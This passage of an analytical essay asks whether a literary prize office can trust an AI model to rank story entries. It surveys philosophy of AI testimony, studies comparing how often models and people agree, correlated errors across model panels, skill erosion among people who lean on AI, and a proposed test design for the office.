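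Stories have no equivalent of a failed replication, but the prize office could test the model by editing them. Suppose an editor removes only the groom's absent brother from the wedding story, so that the ornate descriptions lose their purpose. A model that had learned what the jurors value should now score the story lower. If the score doesn't change, the model was probably responding to the ornate style alone. Putting the fishermen's dialogue into standard spelling should make little difference to the score. The jurors would have to decide which edits ought to matter, so this would test whether the model had learned their standard, not whether the standard was a good one.

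A harder test is to let writers try to raise the model's score. They could revise their stories repeatedly, seeing only the score, while jurors who don't know the scores read each version. If the scores keep rising after the jurors stop seeing any improvement, the writers have found a proxy for quality. A model might pass every test on old entries and still fail this one, because nobody wrote the old entries to raise its score.

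The cases where the model and the jurors disagree may be the most informative. The office could ask the jurors to reread those stories, mixed with others chosen at random, without telling them which are which or what the model predicted. People sometimes change their minds on a second reading, and the random stories would show how often. If the jurors moved towards the model's verdicts much more often than that, the model would have captured something in their own standard that they had missed the first time.

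## When to rely on an automated judge

If the jurors did come to agree with the model's verdicts on a second reading, the prize office might want to accept its verdicts on some of next year's entries without checking them. Many philosophers would say that this isn't relying on testimony, because testimony needs a speaker who means what she says and can answer for it. On their view, the model's ranking of the ferry story first is more like a thermometer reading than a colleague's opinion.

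### Whether a machine can testify

According to *AI-Testimony, Conversational AIs, and Our Anthropocentric Theory of Testimony* (Freiman, 2024), this view requires a testifier to intend to tell somebody something, to be open to criticism for getting it wrong, and to be someone a hearer can trust. Machines seem to fail all three requirements. Sanford Goldberg points out that when a computer gives a wrong answer, people blame the programmer or their own use of it. Annette Baier held that trust can be betrayed, whereas a machine that breaks down can only disappoint us.

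The requirement about intention looks the weakest, since Sylvia Plath's diaries inform their readers although she may not have meant anyone to read them. The requirement about responsibility is harder to dismiss. Sparrow and Flenady (2025), in *The Testimony Gap*, follow the philosopher Robert Brandom, for whom asserting something means committing oneself to defend it. Brandom imagines a parrot that reliably squawks "That is red!" at red things. A listener can infer that something red is nearby, as she could from a light sensor, but the parrot has made no claim and can't be asked for reasons. Sparrow and Flenady think AI output is similar, and can justify a belief only if a person vouches for it and remains answerable if it turns out to be wrong. That person needn't understand how the machine works. It may be enough that she has seen it give reliable results over time and that her peers respect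 her judgement.

This gives a defender of machines most of what they need. Anyone who has watched the parrot for long enough has evidence about red things, whether or not the parrot can assert anything, but they have no one else to hold responsible. In Craig's terms, the parrot is a good source of information but not an informant. *Cooperative Speech, Semantic Competence, and AI* (2025) uses a different theory of assertion to reach a similar position, that a system that can't be a cooperative speaker can't assert but may still transmit knowledge in another way.

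Freiman proposes a separate category, "AI-testimony", for statements that an AI generates without direct human involvement and that seem to the hearer much like a human's. Responsibility stays with the people and institutions behind the system. The likeness to a human speaker explains why people treat such output as testimony, but it gives them no reason to believe it. Bell (2026), in *The Turk Is Mechanical, and Yet He Plays*, doubts that new categories help much and suggests treating an AI as if it were a testifier, purely for modelling purposes. The office can then ask what it would ask about a new juror. Questions about competence carry over easily, but those about honesty need some adapting, since a model has no relatives among the entrants but may have a bias from training that does the same damage.

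Learning from human critics isn't enough to make a model a reliable judge either. *Grounding Without Corrective Control* (2026) argues that a model trained on text learns from people's testimony but doesn't gain the standing to testify itself. It predicts that training preserves the general patterns of a practice better than the details of who said what, or what later undermined those claims. A model might therefore learn how critics praise restraint but not which critics later withdrew their praise.

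Lange (2025), in *Epistemic Deference to AI*, thinks reliability can make a system an authority even if it has no beliefs or intentions. He thinks a user should add the system's output to her own reasons, not replace them with it. The argument for replacing them is that if the system is right more often than she is, mixing in her own opinions will make her less accurate. Lange rejects this, partly because the system may have missed something and its output gives no sign when a question is beyond its competence. In his view, she should hold back from deferring if the question lies outside the area where the system has been tested, if the system has shown bias or recurring errors, if a comparably reliable judge disagrees, or if she knows something that the output probably doesn't take into account.

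The last exception is risky, because anyone who dislikes a verdict can think of something the system missed. In Meehl's study, counsellors who could overrule a formula tended to do worse than the formula. A juror should probably use the exception only for facts she can name, such as having seen the ferry story's plot in a published novel.

### How often models agree with people

If reliability is what counts, an automated judge needs a track record. Magnus (2025) argues in *On trusting chatbots* that the ways people assess more familiar sources don't transfer well to chatbots, so impressions are a poor substitute for that record. Researchers usually compare how often a model agrees with people to how often people agree with one another.

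*The Alien Space of Science* (2026) asked experts to compare ten pairs of AI-generated research reports, with five experts judging each pair. For *Improving Diversity in LLM Short Story Generation* (2026), people and a model labelled 100 samples for features such as genre, tone and completeness. *Retell, Reward, Repeat* (2026) compared ratings of 200 stories for qualities such as logic and completeness.

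| What they judged | Model and people | People with one another |
|---|---|---|
| Ten pairs of research reports | 68% agreement | 58% agreement |
| Features of 100 story samples | 89.9% agreement | 91.6% agreement |
| Narrative qualities of 200 stories | correlation of .44 | correlation of .40 |

A model can agree with people more often than they agree with each other if its verdicts are more consistent than theirs. Suppose that one report in each pair is better by the experts' shared standard, and that each expert independently picks it 70 per cent of the time. Two experts then agree 0.7² + 0.3² = 58 per cent of the time, as they did. To agree with a single expert 68 per cent of the time, the model would have to pick the better report 95 per cent of the time, which would be excellent. But with only ten pairs, the true rate of agreement could plausibly be as low as 54 per cent, which would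 mean that the model picked the better report only 60 per cent of the time, less often than a typical expert.

The two story comparisons also favour the model slightly, because both measured it against the combined verdict of several people, a steadier target than the one they used for individual people.

Other results are less encouraging. *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models* (2026) compared a model's ratings of human-written stories with people's ratings on 11 qualities. The rank correlation exceeded .30 only for elaboration. Ignoring ties, a correlation of .30 means that the model and the people put about 65 of every 100 pairs of stories in the same order. For surprise, the correlation was .01, about what chance would give. People may disagree among themselves about what is surprising, in which case no judge could do well. But in a study described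 in the survey *Narrative Theory-Driven LLM Methods for Automatic Story Generation and Understanding* (2026), people agreed strongly about stories' psychological depth, and models still correlated with them at only .51 on average.

The survey also reports that models rank story-writing systems much as people do, but agree with people only weakly or moderately about individual stories. This makes sense because a system's rank averages over many stories, which cancels many of the model's mistakes. That averaging doesn't help when a model judges a prize, because the prize goes to one story.

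Automated judges of research proposals often agree with people, but not always. In *Reinforcing Agentic Creativity in Scientific Ideation with Night Science* (2026), a model that predicts citations matched human annotators' choices in 46 of 60 comparisons of likely impact, and GPT-5.1 matched them in 43 of 60 comparisons of originality.

Some of the models' mistakes are systematic. All nine models that Kohli tested favoured the answer labelled A, despite instructions meant to prevent this. Model judges can also favour longer answers, which is a problem for a prize whose best story may be only nine pages long. A model may also favour its own writing, or that of a closely related model. Choosing its own story isn't enough to show bias, since that story may be better, but the office has reason to worry if the model rates its own story above one that jurors, not knowing who wrote either, consider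 just as good.

### Many models, few votes

If the office consults several similar models, the panel may count for little more than one judge. The models learn from much of the same text and go through similar training, so a misleading pattern in that text can mislead all of them. Kohli's nine models came from seven families but were worth only about two independent judges. Their main task was to decide whether one sentence follows from another, and Kohli counted the most common answer among a hundred people as correct.

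When all nine models agreed, they were wrong 9.1 per cent of the time, compared with about one time in 5,000 if their mistakes had been independent. Choosing models from different companies didn't solve the problem, since each of the three pairs whose mistakes matched most closely combined models from different companies. Asking the models to reason step by step made their mistakes more alike. Kohli estimates that ten people answering the same questions were worth four to six independent judges, so people share errors too, but less than the models do.

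*SynthAVE* (2026) used 21 combinations of model and prompt to label products for online shops, and together they were equivalent to about 2.6 independent judges. Errors correlated at .53 within a family of models and .34 between families, so adding a model from a new family helped more than adding a new prompt.

The *SynthAVE* panel still beat all its members, whereas Kohli's panel never beat its best member and usually did worse. A panel may be worth having anyway, because the office won't know in advance which model is best. But 21 models preferring the ferry story is much weaker evidence than 21 readers preferring it. Nobody seems to have measured shared errors in literary verdicts, which would be hard without an agreed list of right answers.

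### A proof and a ranking

For some machine verdicts, the author's reliability doesn't matter. In October 2026, as *The New York Times* reported in *How AI just blew up a key tenet of computer science* (2026), an OpenAI system refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which many results in computer science had relied on. The hypothesis concerns 3-SAT, a type of puzzle made up of yes-or-no choices and conditions on them. Each condition specifies answers to three of the choices and is met if at least one of those answers is chosen. According to the hypothesis, the time needed to find out whether all the conditions can be met must grow exponentially with the number of choices. The complexity theorist Lance Fortnow reported in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (October 2026) that the refutation came with a machine-checked proof in Lean and that researchers posted simpler proofs within days. Anthropic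 posted a separate refutation the same month, in *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT*.

Lean is a computer program that accepts a proof only if every step follows from earlier ones by fixed rules. The check doesn't depend on whether the source of the proof is expert, honest or able to understand it. People still have to confirm that the formal statement means the same as the original hypothesis, but reading one statement is much easier than following a long proof. They also have to rely on Lean itself, though thousands of people use it.

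No program can check in this way that the ferry story is better than the wedding story. *No Certificate, No Categorical Speech Act* (2026) helps to explain what is missing by distinguishing the grounds for a claim from responsibility for it. A certificate, such as a formal proof, gives people grounds they can inspect and contest, while responsibility requires someone to accept it, and neither provides the other. The prize office can find somebody to vouch for a model's ranking, but that person can point only to the model's record. Even a proof that the model had calculated its scores correctly wouldn't show whether the higher-scoring story was better.

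A jury can check some of the reasons in a model's report. If the report mentions a lie that the narrator tells on the second page, a juror can turn to that page and decide for herself how much the lie matters, as she would if a colleague had pointed it out. A report that directs her attention may therefore be more useful than a score, though a model could also support a poor verdict by selecting true remarks.

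Mathematicians must make such judgements too. Lean can establish that the hypothesis is false, but not that refuting it was more important than proving another theorem.

### Moral advice that people prefer

Answers to moral questions are also hard to check, and people often like the ones that models give. *AI language model rivals expert ethicist in perceived moral expertise* (Dillion, Mondal and colleagues, 2025) compared advice from GPT-4o, which OpenAI has since replaced, with advice from the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah, who writes the *New York Times* column "The Ethicist". Nine hundred people rated advice on 50 dilemmas and found the model's more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and correct. According to The Decoder, the ratings differed significantly on every quality except nuance.

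Neuroscience News' *AI Outperforms Humans in Moral Judgments* describes an earlier study with a similar result. In it, 299 American adults rated GPT-4's moral reasoning above people's on almost every measure, without knowing the source of each answer. When the researchers then asked them which answers came from a computer, they guessed better than chance, possibly because the computer's answers seemed too good.

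These comparisons are weak evidence about who gives better advice. The human answers in the earlier study came from university undergraduates, and *Stylistic Language Drives Perceived Moral Superiority of LLMs* argues that the model's style earned it the higher ratings. Appiah is a much stronger point of comparison, but he writes for newspaper readers, who may want something different from what the raters wanted. The raters were also ordinary people recruited online, and Hume would have asked what qualified them to judge. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus told Scientific American that such findings should be treated with some skepticism because the columnist's questions are so difficult.

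In a fairer comparison, a third person would rewrite both sets of advice in the same style and length. If raters still preferred the model's advice, its content would be the likely reason. Researchers could also ask people who followed the advice a year later whether they regretted it, although people can be content with having done something wrong.

Ratings also don't show how much people would rely on a model. People tend to trust moral advice less when they think it came from an AI, even if the wording is identical. Someone like Eleanor, who wanted to know whether eating meat was wrong, might gain more from a model's reasons than from its verdict, because she could look into the reasons herself. But if the fluent wording alone persuaded her, she would gain neither knowledge nor understanding.

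### What happens to the jurors' skill

Even an accurate model could do harm if jurors stopped practising. Future models would then learn from the verdicts of less skilled people. No study seems to have tested this for judgements of art, but there is evidence from other kinds of work.

*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports randomised trials with 1,222 people on tasks such as arithmetic and reading comprehension. People who used an AI for about ten minutes and then lost access to it did worse and gave up more often than people who had never had it. Ten minutes is too short to lose a skill, so the effect may be mostly a loss of patience, which a juror also needs when they have to read a slow story twice.

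The effect of AI on learning seems to depend on the kind of help it gives. *When AI Builds Skill, and When It Erodes It* (Tsipursky, 2026) describes an experiment by Hamsa Bastani and colleagues with nearly 1,000 high-school mathematics students. An unrestricted chatbot raised practice scores by 48 per cent, and an AI tutor designed to guide students instead of giving them answers raised them by 127 per cent. In a later exam without AI, students who had used the chatbot scored 17 per cent worse than those who had practised without AI, while students who had used the tutor did no worse. Tsipursky also mentions a study in which inexperienced employees seemed to keep what they had learned with an AI's help.

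Experienced professionals may also be at risk. *Is AI ruining our skills?* (Lenharo, 2026) reports evidence that relying on AI weakens the abilities of physicians and software engineers. *People Who Entrust Tasks to AI Are Losing Critical Thinking Skills* (Al-Sibai, 2025) describes a survey in which 319 people who use AI at work reported thinking less critically when they trusted it more. The survey relied on self-reports, and people may reasonably think less hard about tasks that a tool does well.

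On this evidence, the newcomer would probably learn little from a model that scores stories for her. She might learn something, as she did from her colleague, if a model prompted her to say what the characters in the wedding story were discussing just before each long description.

The archive can deteriorate even if nobody loses any skill. Suppose the model and the jury, judging separately, would agree on 80 of 100 pairs of stories. Next year the jurors see the model's choices first, and adopt them in half of the cases where they would have disagreed. They now agree on 90 pairs, so the model appears to have improved. But the archive records ten choices that the jury would have rejected on its own as the jury's verdicts, and the next model will learn from them. The office can prevent this by recording each juror's verdict before she sees the model's.

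### A test for the prize office

The office could adapt the design of *The Alien Space of Science*, using many more than ten pairs. Before the jury meets, someone outside the jury sorts this year's 400 entries into 200 pairs of roughly similar quality, because easy pairs would make the model look more reliable than it is. The office removes the writers' names and shuffles the order. The five jurors, and two experienced readers who trained elsewhere, each choose the better story in every pair without consulting anyone. The entries are unpublished, so the model can't have learned their reputations.

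The model judges every pair in both orders, and a pair counts against it if its choice changes. The model passes this part if it agrees with individual jurors, and with the outside readers, at least as often as those people agree with one another. With 200 pairs, each rate of agreement has a margin of error of about plus or minus seven percentage points, so a narrow pass is weak evidence. If the model agrees often with the jurors but rarely with the outside readers, it has probably learned the house style.

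The office should then look for particular faults. It can add a dull page to some of the stories and see whether their scores rise. It can mix in stories that the same model wrote, and compare the model's preference for them with that of readers who don't know their origin. It should also check which kinds of story the model and the jury disagree on, because a model that agrees with the jury on 70 per cent of pairs might still go wrong on nearly every story in dialect, and the average would hide that.

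A model that passed would be good enough to act as one more reader, or to pick out stories that deserve another look. The office might also let it set aside the weakest two hundred entries, since conference reviewers were better at spotting poor papers than at choosing the best. Jurors should still read a random sample of the rejected stories. A sample of forty would give little protection, because if the model had wrongly rejected five good stories, the sample would miss all five about a third of the time. The office would need to read more, or keep sampling for several years.

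The test measures agreement over many pairs, so passing it would not qualify the model to choose between the ferry story and the wedding story, a single close decision on which good jurors may disagree. A pass also would not show that the jury's taste is good, or allow the office to count several similar models as several votes. The office should repeat the test whenever the model changes, and every year even if it doesn't, because writers who know that a model reads the entries can revise their stories to suit it. Jurors would have to keep judging some stories without the model, both for the test and to stay in practice.

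The entrants signed a form accepting a jury's decision. To ask for their consent fairly, the office has to tell them on the form if a model is going to reject stories that no juror has read. Somebody at the office also has to sign the rejections in her own name, because a writer who wants to know why her story failed can't hold the model to account.
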